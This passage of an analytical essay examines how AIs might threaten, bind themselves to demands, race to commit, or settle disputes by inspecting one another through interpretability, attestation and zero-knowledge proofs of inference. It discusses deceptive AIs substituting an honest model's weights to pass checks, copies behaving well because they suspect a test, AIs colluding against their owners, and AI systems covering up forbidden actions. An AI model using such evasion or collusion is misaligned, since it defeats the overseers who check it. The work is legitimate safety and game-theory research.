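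The illustration leaves out anyone who might punish the threatener, such as a court or the target's allies. An expected penalty of more than 2.2 per threat would stop the threats at every level in the table. Clifton's claim is therefore most worrying when nobody can punish the AI making the threat.

Interpretability could also make an AI's statements more credible to humans. For example, a person guarding its internet access might believe an offer or a threat that would otherwise sound made up.

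### Firm demands that don't fit together

The other danger is incompatible commitments. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two agents must divide 10. Each binds itself to a demand of either 4 or 6 before it learns what the other has demanded. If the demands add up to 10 or less, each gets what it asked for. Otherwise they fight, and both get nothing. Each agent thinks there is a 70% chance the other will demand 4 and a 30% chance it will demand 6.

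An agent that demands 4 gets 4 for certain. An agent that demands 6, and thinks the other has a 70% chance of demanding 4, expects $0.7 \times 6 = 4.2$. Both therefore demand 6, and both get nothing. Both calculated correctly but were slightly too hopeful about each other, since demanding 6 is the better choice whenever the chance that the other demands 4 is above two thirds.

A more destructive fight would make the agents more cautious. If each also lost 10 in the fight, an agent should demand 6 only if it was more than 87.5% sure that its opponent was modest. But two agents that were each 90% sure would still demand 6, and the result would be much worse.

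Schelling described the same problem with offers sent by letter. Suppose an offer becomes binding when its author signs it, but the other side learns of it only when the letter arrives. If the letters cross, both sides are bound to incompatible offers, and there is no sale. Miller and colleagues give a version with AIs that rewrite their goals. An AI that would find it terrible to get less than 80% of the $100 will probably get its $80 from an ordinary opponent, but two such AIs bargaining with each other will get nothing.

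Better proof of commitments does not solve this problem. Clifton points out that however good agents are at commitment and disclosure, they will sometimes have to commit while uncertain about what others have committed to. Proof can even make the problem worse, because agents who can prove their commitments have more reason to make ones they can't escape. People whose final offers clash can often find an excuse to make new ones, which agents bound in this way could not do.

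As Schelling observed, the danger may discourage agents from committing, but it need not discourage all of them. Miller and colleagues consider a population of AIs with either aggressive or passive goals. The aggressive ones get their way against the passive ones but waste a lot of resources when they fight each other. The population settles into a mixture because each type does better as it becomes rarer. In the original version of the illustration, where agents that fight lose only the deal, the population settles when a third of the agents demand 6, so one pair in nine fights.

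An AI might also behave this way without having chosen any commitment. Clifton describes agents that would rather punish an opponent indefinitely than accept less than their preferred deal. Two such agents that preferred different deals would fight as if they had made incompatible commitments. Training could produce similar attitudes by accident. For instance, if training selects the AIs that do best relative to their opponents, an AI can improve its ranking by giving up some of its own score to reduce an opponent's score by more.

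### The race to commit first

An agent that could read its opponent before choosing a demand would avoid the clash. If it saw a demand of 6, it would ask for 4. But an agent that expects others to read it has a reason to commit before they do.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that this could push AIs into committing much too early. The argument concerns agents that choose actions only by their expected consequences and don't care who started a dispute. Kokotajlo calls such agents bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who is likely to give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats themselves. If two of them play chicken, a game in which drivers race toward each other and the first to swerve loses, the one who visibly throws out the steering wheel first will win.

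Committing "first" here means committing before learning about the other agent's commitment, even if the other agent committed earlier by the clock. An AI that thinks for a long time about what its rivals might have committed to may find that its best remaining choice is to give in to them. This gives it a reason to commit before it has thought very hard, when it is most likely to commit to something foolish.

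Even a commitment to fairness can be foolish. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish bullies but define bullying differently. One objects to anyone who demands more than the Nash bargaining solution, and the other to anyone who demands more than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. These are two standard mathematical definitions of a reasonable deal, and they often give different answers. Suppose A and B have to divide 10 units of fuel, and B can use all of it but A can use only 5. The Nash solution picks the split with the largest product of the two gains, which gives each of them 5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain, which is 5 for A and 10 for B, so A gets 3⅓ and B gets 6⅔. If A has committed to the first standard and B to the second, each will see the other as a bully. In Kokotajlo's example, the AIs meet many years after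 making their commitments and end up in all-out war.

Kokotajlo thinks the stakes are high enough for this outcome to deserve much more thought, but doesn't claim it is the most likely one. Devastating threats and costly fights are fairly rare among humans today, but several things that keep them rare might not apply to AIs. People can't make a lifelong vow of revenge on a whim, whereas an AI might only have to change its code. AIs could also find it easier to make commitments credible and be harder to retaliate against.

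Seeing the other side's commitment first can be a disadvantage. If only two demands are possible, an agent that sees its opponent commit to 6 can at least take 4 and avoid a fight. If the opponent could demand any amount, it could commit to 9, and the agent would have to choose between 1 and nothing. The agent might then be better off without the tool that let it see the commitment. Schelling noted that being out of reach can help, since a kidnapper who can't contact the victim's family can't collect a ransom. Similarly, an AI might gain by refusing to inspect other AIs, as long as they know about the refusal before they commit. If every AI refused, none would have a reason to commit early to influence the others. But they would then choose their demands without seeing one another's, as in the earlier illustration, and some of those demands would clash.

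One reply is that only foolish agents would reward whoever commits first. Suppose an agent thinks a fair split of 10 is 5 each, and its opponent demands 6. The agent can accept with a probability slightly below 5/6 and otherwise refuse, which leaves both with nothing. The opponent then expects slightly less than $6 \times \tfrac{5}{6} = 5$, so it would have done better to ask for 5. The opponent gains nothing by committing earlier, and the agent can deter it without threatening certain conflict.

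This rule makes an honest disagreement about fairness less dangerous but not harmless. In the fuel example, A would accept B's demand for 6⅔ slightly less than 75% of the time, so if B sincerely thought its demand was fair and stuck to it, they would still fail to agree in about a quarter of cases. The rule also works only on opponents that respond to incentives. An agent that never gives in to threats can't be exploited by them, but an opponent that has already bound itself to punish refusals will still carry out the punishment. That opponent may have adopted its policy for the same reason the agent did, to avoid losing out by compromising.

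Another reply is that an AI that commits early gives up the chance to use anything it learns later, which is a greater loss if it really can't change its mind. AIs that can commit perfectly might therefore do so more cautiously than people, who can only commit imperfectly. This should slow the race to commit, but it may not stop it, because the AI that commits early gets the benefit while others share the risk of a clash. Even some people who rank commitment races among the most important problems in AI expect that AIs would probably squabble, fight occasionally and then settle into a stable society.

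AIs could also commit in ways that leave room for correction. Clifton suggests a hierarchy of conditional commitments, in which two agents whose first commitments clash would try to resolve the clash through a second bargaining process, then a third if necessary. Clifton also mentions a related idea, the safe Pareto improvement, which is a kind of failsafe for incompatible commitments. Another proposal is a mandatory delay before any commitment becomes binding. Each agent would then confirm or withdraw its commitment, possibly depending on what the others had decided. Agents might race to gain an advantage during the delay, so the rules would have to deal with that.

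Clifton also suggests giving people who oversee AIs a manual on which kinds of reasoning about commitments to encourage or discourage. The manual would matter most early on, because AIs may become able to start destructive conflicts before they can examine one another or foresee the consequences of their own commitments. An AI could put off thinking about what its rivals might demand until it had found a good way to bargain. It would have less reason to rush if it could verify that its rivals were waiting too.

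## The argument that mutual transparency prevents conflict

AIs that could inspect one another might also have fewer reasons to fight. People who hope for this draw on research about wars between countries, which often begin because neither side can check what the other claims or promises. If AIs could check these things, they might settle disputes that people would have fought over.

### Why rational sides fight

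Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why leaders who weigh the losses war brings sometimes go to war anyway. A war ends with some division of whatever the sides were fighting over. Both would have done better to agree on that division beforehand and avoid the losses from fighting. One side's expectation of winning doesn't explain the war, because the other side could have conceded just as much without one.

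Fearon showed that a better deal exists under very broad conditions. Let the whole prize be worth 1, let $p$ be the chance that A wins, and let $c_A$ and $c_B$ be the costs of war to each side. A then expects $p - c_A$ from fighting and B expects $1 - p - c_B$, so both prefer any deal that gives A a share $x$ with

$$p - c_A < x < p + c_B.$$

The range of settlements that both sides prefer to war is generally wider when the war would be more destructive. The proof that such settlements exist assumes that the sides can divide the prize as finely as they like and that neither enjoys gambling with it.

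One reason they may still miss such a deal is that they have private information and an incentive to lie about it. Fearon argues that rational leaders can disagree about who would win only if at least one side knows something the other doesn't. They could avoid the war by sharing what they know, but a rival has little reason to believe a claim of strength that a weak country would also make. In July 1914, Russia warned Germany that it could not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning had little effect.

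Ten years earlier, Russia had underestimated Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they could win a war, while the Japanese chief of staff estimated a 50% chance of victory if Japan attacked immediately. Japan had better information about both armies, but Russia would not have believed Japanese boasts, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work. Russia refused to make real concessions, and Japan went to war. Countries can make their warnings more believable by doing something a bluffing country would avoid, such as mobilising troops, but these measures often risk starting a war.

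Countries can also fight when they agree about their relative strength. Suppose, with invented numbers, that countries A and B are dividing 100 this year and another 100 next year. Each side would lose 10 in a war, and the winner of a war this year would take everything in both years. B has a 70% chance of winning this year but would have only a 20% chance next year. Fighting now is worth 130 to B (70% of 200, minus 10). If B waits, A can give it at most 100 this year and will offer it only 10 next year, since B could then get no more by fighting. B would get at most 110 by waiting, so it attacks this year.

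Both would prefer a deal in which B got 100 this year and 40 next year. B would get 140 in total and A would get 60, more than the 50 A expects from the war. But B can't rely on A to hand over the 40 once A is stronger. Fearon calls this a commitment problem and argues that it explains preventive wars, in which a declining country attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later.

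Fearon also considers disputes over things that the sides can't divide, such as which prince should take a throne, but finds this explanation less convincing. The sides can usually add money to the deal, take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses, for example, have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. But Clifton points out that the loser of a lottery has no reason to accept the result without some commitment to honour it.

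AIs that could read each other might be able to solve both main problems. A strong AI could prove its strength instead of just claiming it, and an AI that expected to become stronger could prove that it would keep its promises afterward.

### What verification would change

An example with invented numbers shows how verification could prevent a war. A and B dispute 100 units, and each would lose 10 units by fighting. B is either strong, with a 50% chance of winning, or weak, with a 20% chance. B knows which it is, but A thinks the two are equally likely. A makes a single offer, and B either accepts it or fights. A strong B expects 40 from a war (50 minus 10) and a weak B expects 10 (20 minus 10), so A only needs to consider offering 40 or 10.

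| | A offers 10 | A offers 40 |
|---|---|---|
| **B is weak** | B accepts, A gets 90 | B accepts, A gets 60 |
| **B is strong** | B fights, A expects 40 | B accepts, A gets 60 |
| **A's average** | 65 | 60 |

A offers 10, and the two go to war whenever B is strong. If A could verify B's strength, it would offer 40 to a strong B and 10 to a weak one. A would then get 75 on average, and nobody would fight.

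A less accurate tool can prevent wars or cause them. If the tool is right 80% of the time, A will still make the low offer to the 20% of strong opponents that look weak. If 50 out of 100 opponents are strong, 10 would fight, compared with all 50 without the tool.

But suppose that only 30 of the 100 opponents are weak. Without a tool, A offers all of them 40, because the low offer is worth the risk only if the chance of weakness is above 40%, and nobody fights. With the tool, 24 weak opponents and 14 strong ones look weak. Since 63% of these really are weak, A offers them 10, and the 14 strong ones fight. A would still want the tool, because it raises A's average from 60 to 64.4. Clifton warned of this kind of result, in which small improvements in disclosure could increase the losses from conflict. A tool that was right 95% of the time would still cause three or four wars.

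### Why agents might reveal what they know

A may also need B's cooperation to verify anything. In the illustration, a strong B has no particular reason to help, because it gets 40 whether it fights or settles, and A keeps everything saved by avoiding war. B would have a reason to help if it could bargain for part of the savings.

Economists also have a more general argument that agents will disclose voluntarily, through a process called unraveling. Grossman and Milgrom each published a version of it in 1981. Suppose ten AIs have strengths from 1 to 10. Each can prove its strength but can't fake the proof, and a rival assumes that any silent AI has the average strength of the silent ones. At first that average is 5.5, so the AIs with strengths of 6 or more prove their strength to avoid looking weaker than they are. The average of the rest is then 3, so the 4 and the 5 prove theirs too. The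 3 and then the 2 follow, and the rival can work out that the only silent AI is the weakest.

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) lists several exceptions. An AI may stay silent because it can't prove anything, and if its rival knows this is possible, silence is no longer clear evidence of weakness. Proof may also take substantial resources. Even when every AI can easily provide it, proving one fact may reveal another that the AI needs to hide.

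DiGiovanni and Clifton give an example of two countries on the verge of war. One has a weak point in one of two places. Its rival would gain by attacking the right place but lose more by attacking the wrong one, so if both places are equally likely, it attacks neither. Inspectors sent to assess the country's army would also discover where the weak point is. If the rival thinks the country's army is probably weak, a country with a strong army may refuse the inspection and fight, even though it could have proved its strength. Suppose that in the illustration above, B would lose 8 if its weak point were attacked. A strong B that admitted the inspectors would get an offer of 40 but then lose 8, so it would do better to keep them out and go to war.

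### Inspections that reveal too much

Fear of revealing too much has often prevented arms control. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that a deal to limit weapons requires monitoring that is good enough to catch cheating but doesn't reveal so much that the monitoring country would rather exploit what it learns than keep the deal. If monitoring that is good enough to catch cheating also reveals too much, no deal is possible. In their model, if monitoring revealed nothing else of military value, the two sides could always find a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, even with imperfect monitoring.

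Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, which senior American officials took as a sign that it was hiding weapons. Meanwhile, the United States was helping Iraqis trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The Iraqi office that hid the weapons programmes was also responsible for Saddam's personal security, so inspecting the programmes would have revealed a lot about his security. Coe and Vaynman argue that without this problem, Iraq could have proved that it had stopped, and the 2003 war would not have happened.

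Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of its army and air force partly because they would have shown how low its stocks of war material were. But the great powers agreed to limit large warships. These took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could count them without inspections. In the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated a treaty banning land-based intermediate-range missiles. The American negotiators dropped their demand to inspect any site at any time, partly because they did not want Soviet inspectors to have the same access to American factories. Instead, they proposed placing a sensor at one missile factory that could detect whether a missile leaving the site was of a banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles.

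The arms races that Coe and Vaynman studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. Their cases are therefore important, but fear of inspection did not necessarily cause all of this spending. The evidence is also uneven, since the Soviet government's internal discussions are less accessible than the American government's.

An AI that gave a rival its weights would let the rival inspect everything at once. With good enough tools, the rival could look for the AI's real strength, the worst deal it would accept and any inputs that made it malfunction. A probe used to answer one agreed question would be more like the sensor at the missile factory. A third party could run the probe and share only the answer, although Coe and Vaynman note that third parties work only if both sides trust them. Iraq had reason to distrust inspectors because the CIA had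 infiltrated earlier teams.

### Disclosure with conditions

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose conditional disclosure, in which an agent reveals private information only if the other side can't misuse it. In their model, each agent has a type, which includes everything it knows privately, such as its strength and the location of its weak point. Agents start with the same beliefs about how likely each type is. After learning its own type, each agent submits a commitment device, a rule that determines, based on the other agents' devices, which of them will learn the agent's type and what the agent will do. An agent can keep its type secret but can't lie about it. The agents can also coordinate using a random signal they all see, such as a coin toss.

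Their main theorem describes exactly which payoffs are possible in equilibrium. There must be some joint plan that produces the payoffs, and each agent must expect at least as much as it could get if all the others tried to hold its payoff down. In symbols, an agent $j$ of type $t_j$ must expect a payoff $x_j(t_j)$ such that

$$x_j(t_j) \ge \max_{a_j} \mathbb{E}\left[\,u_j\big(t, a_j, \tau_{-j}(t_{-j})\big) \mid t_j\,\right].$$

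Here $t$ is the list of everyone's types, $u_j$ is agent $j$'s payoff and $a_j$ is the action it takes in response to the punishment, $\tau_{-j}$. The punishment can depend on the other agents' types, $t_{-j}$, which they share among themselves but hide from agent $j$. Any deal that wastes nothing is possible in equilibrium as long as it gives everyone this minimum.

The proof constructs a device for each agent that reveals the agent's type and follows the plan if all the other devices are the agreed ones. If an agent submits a different device, the others reveal nothing and punish that agent. The agent can't do better under the punishment than under the plan, so it has no reason to deviate.

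In the illustration, B could use a device that reveals B's type only if A's device binds A to leave the weak point alone and to offer 45 to a strong B. A strong B would then get 45 and A would get 55, whereas each would expect only 40 from a war. The condition protects B's secret, and because B must prove its strength, a weak B can't claim the same offer. Earlier theorems about commitment devices without verifiable disclosure had to exclude deals that gave anyone a reason to lie about their type, which sometimes excluded every efficient deal.

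The theorem shows that peace can be an equilibrium, but not that AIs would reach it. Many wasteful outcomes meet the same conditions, and the AIs might each insist on a different peaceful deal. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe their framework as an idealised standard and say that neither AI systems nor human institutions currently have the abilities it assumes. The framework also counts only the payoffs of the agents in the game. Two AIs conspiring against their owners could use conditional disclosure to conspire more efficiently.

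The devices in the theorem cooperate only with the exact devices everyone agreed on. To relax this requirement, DiGiovanni and Clifton design a program that simulates the other programs to see whether they would disclose and cooperate. To prevent endless simulation, each program sometimes cooperates without a full check, which a cheat can exploit. If a program does this with probability $\epsilon$ at each step and the largest possible payoff is $\bar{u}$, a cheat gains at most $\bar{u}\,((1-\epsilon)^{-2} - 1)$. When $\epsilon$ is 1%, this limit is about 2% of the largest payoff.

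An AI that shares its code to prove what it will do may also reveal private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping that information in a separate module, or having each AI put a copy of itself in a secure box, where the copies could read each other completely but not affect anything outside. The copies would report only what the commitment devices allowed, and if one tried to send out anything else, the box would delete its contents.

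The box solves the problem of secrecy, but the copies still have to understand what they read. DiGiovanni and Clifton note that a neural network's commitments may be implicit in its weights, and that AIs trained separately may not understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinate. Interpretability would help with this. The AIs would also need attestation, or something like it, to show that the copies in the box matched the AIs outside.

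### Making conflict less destructive

AIs might still fail to agree, for instance because of incompatible commitments, but they could arrange beforehand to make failure less harmful. One way to do this is a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. Part of the idea's appeal is that the agents don't have to agree on what a fair deal would be. The Center on Long-Term Risk published DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* in April 2026.

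One example is simulated conflict. The agents bargain as they otherwise would, but if they fail to agree, they simulate a war and accept the result. In the illustration, A offers 10 and a strong B refuses. If they simulate the war, each expects 50 instead of 40, because neither loses anything to fighting. A's average rises from 65 to 70.

However, a weak B would be tempted to refuse as well, because it would expect 20 from a simulated war and A has offered only 10. If B refused, A's average would fall back to 65, and A would have no reason to take part. The scheme therefore works only if both sides bargain as if the war would be real. DiGiovanni says exactly how agents would define this condition is an open question. Both sides would presumably also have to give the simulation accurate information about their strength, which brings back the problem of disclosure.

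A surrogate goal protects an AI against threats. The AI's designers, or the AI itself when it builds a successor, add a goal that nobody else cares about, so that a threatener can target this goal instead of the original one. In Clifton's example, an AI would treat a threat to simulate clouds as seriously as a threat against something its overseer values. If the AI refuses to give in, the threatener carries out the threat by simulating clouds, which does no real harm.

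The earlier example of threats, again with invented numbers, shows how this might work. A threatener demanded something worth 4, and carrying out the threat would make it lose 5 and the target lose 10. If the threatener would lose only 4.9 by simulating clouds, it would slightly prefer to threaten that instead, as long as the target was just as likely to give in. If the target refused, the two sides would then lose 4.9 in total instead of 15. If the threatener would lose much less by simulating clouds, threats that were previously not worth making might become worthwhile. The surrogate goal also doesn't help targets that give in, which still lose 4.

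These schemes require different amounts of mutual reading. DiGiovanni and colleagues proved in 2024 that, under certain assumptions, agents would each choose the same safe Pareto improvement, and that it would leave none of them worse off than if they had given in completely. The improvement in that proof works by renegotiation, as simulated conflict does. An agent would have to verify how another's commitment would have responded to commitments that nobody made, because otherwise it couldn't tell whether its willingness to take part had led the other agent to demand more. The proof also assumes that the agents commit independently, and that they don't expect others to opt out and bargain harder against those who take part.

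Surrogate goals might require less transparency. A threatener would have to see that the new goal was real, and the AI with that goal would have to be the one making the decisions, but the threatener might not need to read anything else. DiGiovanni treats this as an open question too. Surrogate goals may also work only if an AI adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments.

DiGiovanni expects that advanced AIs would probably use safe Pareto improvements without help, but worries that early AIs or their developers could rule these improvements out by mistake. For example, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. AIs might also make rash commitments that prevented them from using these schemes. In April 2026, DiGiovanni reported that the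 models the centre had tried were mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given a lot of background material.

### What could still go wrong

Supporters of transparency admit that AIs may not have time to become transparent. Clifton considers AIs that can't read each other but could design more transparent successors. If designing them took a long time, an AI that stopped to do it might fall dangerously far behind its rivals. Human research on interpretability could help, since AIs that already had the tools would lose less time.

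AIs may also be able to fight before they can disclose anything reliably. In that case, Clifton writes, early AIs may not be much better than humans at solving problems of private information and commitment. Better tools would reduce this risk only if they arrived before the AIs could do serious damage. Even then, an unreliable tool could cause wars that would not otherwise happen, as the 80% accurate tool in the illustration shows.

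Some facts may be too complex to verify. An AI's willingness to fight could depend on so many things that a rival could discover it only by running computationally demanding simulations of what the AI would do in many situations. The rival would also have to make sure it was simulating the real AI with its real information. Clifton is mainly thinking of complex AI civilisations in the far future, but anyone who runs a copy of a current model to predict its behaviour has a smaller version of the same problem.

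Transparency also can't create a deal if the AIs don't want one. Fearon assumes that both sides lose something by fighting. An AI that valued harming its rival would count some of the damage as a benefit, which would reduce the range of deals it preferred to fighting. If it valued the harm enough, it would prefer fighting to any deal, and a rival that read its goals would learn only that it should prepare for a fight.

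## The argument that interpretability tools would change little between AIs

People who fear AIs reading one another and people who hope for it both assume that the reading would work, and that AIs couldn't get the same results without human interpretability research. Sceptics doubt these assumptions for three reasons. Trained networks may be too hard to read, even for AIs far more capable than people. An AI that had read a network would still need to know that it was dealing with that network. And AIs might find other grounds for trusting each other, or develop the tools themselves whatever human researchers did.

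If AIs can't read each other, interpretability research neither helps a coalition form nor makes peace more likely. If AIs would learn to read each other anyway, both effects will happen eventually, and human research mainly affects when they happen and whether people can read AIs by then.

### Networks that stay hard to read

Early writers on AI safety often imagined advanced AIs as elegant programs built on a theory of intelligence, so that one AI could check another's source code. The 2020 paper *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* argues that this picture fits modern AI poorly. Progress has come mostly from training ever larger systems, and less from understanding how thinking works, so advanced AIs may be as messy inside as human brains. Humans at least share an evolutionary history and have adapted to dealing with one another. Two AIs trained in different ways by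 different companies might lack both advantages, and people could even be better than AIs at showing that they are honest.

Greater intelligence may not help an AI much in reading another AI. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, but nobody could predict a salamander's next movement from a snapshot of its brain. Researchers had a complete map of the 302 neurons in the worm *C. elegans*, but after years of trying they mostly failed to understand how the neurons worked together. One commenter thought the worm was a poor comparison, because the map shows which neurons connect but not how strongly. An AI with another AI's weights would have the connection strengths, and could run the network as many times as it needed.

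Correctly interpreting one of an AI's decisions may not be enough to predict its next one. Suppose a company's sales agent has refused an offer of 40, and a tool correctly shows that the agent expected a better offer from someone else. The buyer now understands the refusal, but still doesn't know whether the agent would accept 45, or whether it would still deliver next year if a rival offered more, because the tool has examined neither decision. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* makes the more general point that being able to interpret an agent's decisions doesn't mean being able to simulate or verify what it will do in a particular bargain. The gap between interpreting and predicting is probably widest when one AI is much more capable than the other, or is trying to mislead it.

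The buyer could run a copy of the agent and give it those choices. One commenter proposed that AIs that can't interpret each other could do this, each simulating the other in a situation where the other could get away with a betrayal. However, the copy might behave well because it realised it was in a simulation. This worry is realistic, since current models sometimes suspect they are being tested without saying so. Interpretability could show whether the copy believed the scenario, so combining the two methods would work better than simulation alone.

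AIs made of separate parts might be easier to read, because a reader could examine one part at a time. But a capable AI's parts probably depend on one another, and the AI could use a trustworthy part for a dishonest purpose. For example, a module that always reports facts accurately can still mislead people if another module controls which facts it receives.

Another commenter was more optimistic and thought that one large network could probably verify another's commitment, because scrutinising a network may be easier than hiding intentions inside it. Nobody has settled which is easier for advanced AIs. The best evidence so far comes from tools for reading current models.

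### How reliable the tools are now

Some of the teams building these tools have turned away from trying to explain whole networks. In December 2025, Nanda, Smith and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring its progress on them. A year later, Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic. The team there had mainly aimed to explain networks fully, but now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

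Anthropic made the change partly because a full explanation has proved difficult. It also did so because AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" at the time. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that turn activations into text, but Lindsey does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

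Some interpretability researchers doubt that human science will ever make such tools highly reliable, meaning roughly a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. The tools introduce errors, and it is hard to be very confident about any complex property of a complex system in untested situations. These researchers don't expect behavioural tests to do better, but they would use both because each is likely to miss different things. They also admit that they can't predict what would happen if huge numbers of AIs did thousands of years' worth of interpretability research in a short time, which is a large exception when the question is how well AIs will be able to read each other.

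Suppose an AI promises to forget how to break into its partner's computers. If the partner had access to the AI's weights, it might be able to detect a false promise. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that had been through "unlearning", training meant to remove dangerous knowledge of cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and examining single neurons helped to show how. Examining single neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that extra training had hidden in models. But that method involves comparing each neuron with the same neuron in the original model, which an AI inspecting a rival probably wouldn't have.

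### How good a test has to be

The reliability that an AI needs depends on what it would gain from trust and lose from betrayal. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that 30% of possible partners are deceptive. A test catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of 100 partners, 3 deceptive ones and 66.5 honest ones would pass on average, so the risk that a partner is deceptive after passing is

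$$\frac{3}{3 + 66.5} \approx 4.3\%.$$

Suppose also that trusting an honest partner gains 1, trusting a deceptive one costs 20, and walking away is worth 0. If the risk is $r$, trusting is worth

$$(1-r) - 20r = 1 - 21r$$

on average. This is positive only if $r$ is below 1/21, or about 4.8%, so a partner that has passed is barely worth trusting.

| Share of deceptive partners that the test catches | Risk after a pass | Average gain from trusting |
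|---|---|---|
| No test | 30% | −5.3 |
| 50% | 18% | −2.9 |
| 90% | 4.3% | 0.09 |
| 99% | 0.4% | 0.91 |

Weaker tests would be enough for smaller stakes. If an AI stood to lose only 4 from betrayal, it could trust a partner that had passed the test that catches half, and if it stood to lose 2, it wouldn't need a test.

Several weak tests could also be as useful as one strong test if they failed independently. If each of four such tests caught half of the deceptive partners and wrongly flagged 5% of the honest ones, only 3.2% of the partners that passed all four would be deceptive. The AI could trust those partners, but it would turn away almost a fifth of the honest ones. In practice, an AI that can fool one tool can probably fool similar ones, so adding tests would help less than this.

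### Whether the AI has seen the real system

The illustration also assumes that the AI tests the same partner it will deal with. A deceptive AI could hand over the weights of an honest model instead. If 10% of deceptive partners could do this, the risk after passing the 90% test would rise from 4.3% to 7.7%, and trusting would lose 0.6 on average. Trusting would lose on average once more than about 1.3% of deceptive partners could do it.

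Researchers who hope that transparency will prevent conflict have suggested that AIs could let others inspect copies of them. When a reader asked how an AI could tell a true copy from a fake, they agreed that the question was important and that ignoring it could make the case for optimism look too strong. They knew of no paper on agents reading each other's code that explained how an agent could get enough evidence that the code it received was real. They had assumed that AIs might solve the problem in ways people can't anticipate, but AIs might also find unexpected ways to deceive one another. The researchers weren't sure whether greater intelligence would help more with verification or with deception.

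An AI could let another AI read its weights directly on the machine it was communicating from. This would rule out some fakes, but the AI on that machine could be a modified copy, while a more powerful original ran somewhere else.

### Fingerprints, trusted chips and proofs

People who use AI over the internet have a similar problem. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that a user can't check that an answer came from the model the developer names. A routing service could have substituted another model to save money, or an attacker could have altered the text, and the user can't reliably tell from the quality of the answer. Companies therefore have their own reasons to develop ways to prove a model's identity, and AIs could use the same methods on each other.

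The simplest method uses a cryptographic fingerprint, a short string of characters computed from a file. Changing a single weight gives a different fingerprint, and finding two files with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. An AI's owner could publish the fingerprint of its weights before a negotiation, and anyone who later received the weights could check that they matched. But a match shows only that the owner handed over the announced file, and the owner could still be running a different one.

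Attestation addresses this with a tamper-resistant chip. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip, which computes fingerprints of the software it loads and signs them with the key. Others can check the signature. Anthropic has published research on running its models in trusted hardware. It suggests that the component that loads the weights might one day require a signature from a safety classifier before the model can run.

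Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, points out that attestation moves trust to the chip's maker. The checker has to rely on the maker's keys and built-in software, and on the chip not leaking secrets through side channels such as its power use. Attestation also works only on certain chips, which don't include Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. A country might not want its AI to depend on keys held by a company in another country. A signed statement from the other AI's owner would be even weaker evidence, since the owner may be cheating.

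Two AIs that had exchanged weights could check each other more simply, by repeating the other's calculation and seeing whether they got the same answer. As Song explains, such checks work if the checker has the weights, everything the model read (including hidden instructions) and the seed, a number that determines its random choices. Customers of a closed model never have these, and an AI whose rival refused to share its weights wouldn't either.

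For such rivals, cryptographic proofs are more promising. The owner first commits to the weights, much like publishing a fingerprint of them. A program then produces a proof that running the committed model on a particular text gives a particular answer. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the checker can confirm this without learning the weights.

Anthropic and outside collaborators released FlashProve, a prototype of this kind, in November 2026. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports tests of it on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights. The owner needs about 39 minutes to commit to the weights, and that commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. One high-end chip can produce proofs for about 110 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, and checking the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes about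 17 seconds. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a company blog post, cites a 2025 preprint whose system needed 150 seconds for each token of a much smaller model. That system ran on one core of an ordinary processor, so FlashProve's better hardware accounts for part of the difference.

A FlashProve proof still takes 72 to 94 times as much computing as running the model normally. Two AIs signing an important treaty could easily do this for a few pages of text. Proving everything an AI does would multiply the computing it needs by the same factor, so AIs would more likely prove only key statements.

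The technology is also immature. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a description of it as "intermediate progress". FlashProve consists of a paper, a computer-checked protocol and working code, and according to Pogorelec, Anthropic does not promise that all three match. *Sable* (2026) describes a rival system without zero-knowledge that suits only open models, because about 20,000 of its proofs would reveal a closed model's weights.

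Song raises a more basic objection to systems like FlashProve. These systems prove what a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers would output, but companies normally run models with rounded fractions. The two versions can give different answers on long texts, or when two possible next words are almost equally likely, and then even an honest owner can't prove the answer the model actually gave. AIs could avoid this by negotiating through the whole-number versions, but they would then have to inspect those versions too.

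Cheaper checks give weaker guarantees. One design in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) was about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge method its authors compared it with. Other cryptographers have cut the time from minutes to milliseconds by committing to every step of a calculation and revealing only a few steps chosen at random. Song also uses random checks, but on the calculations a company really runs. If a fraction $\sigma$ of the work is wrong and the checker examines $k$ random pieces, the chance of catching it is

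$$1 - (1-\sigma)^k.$$

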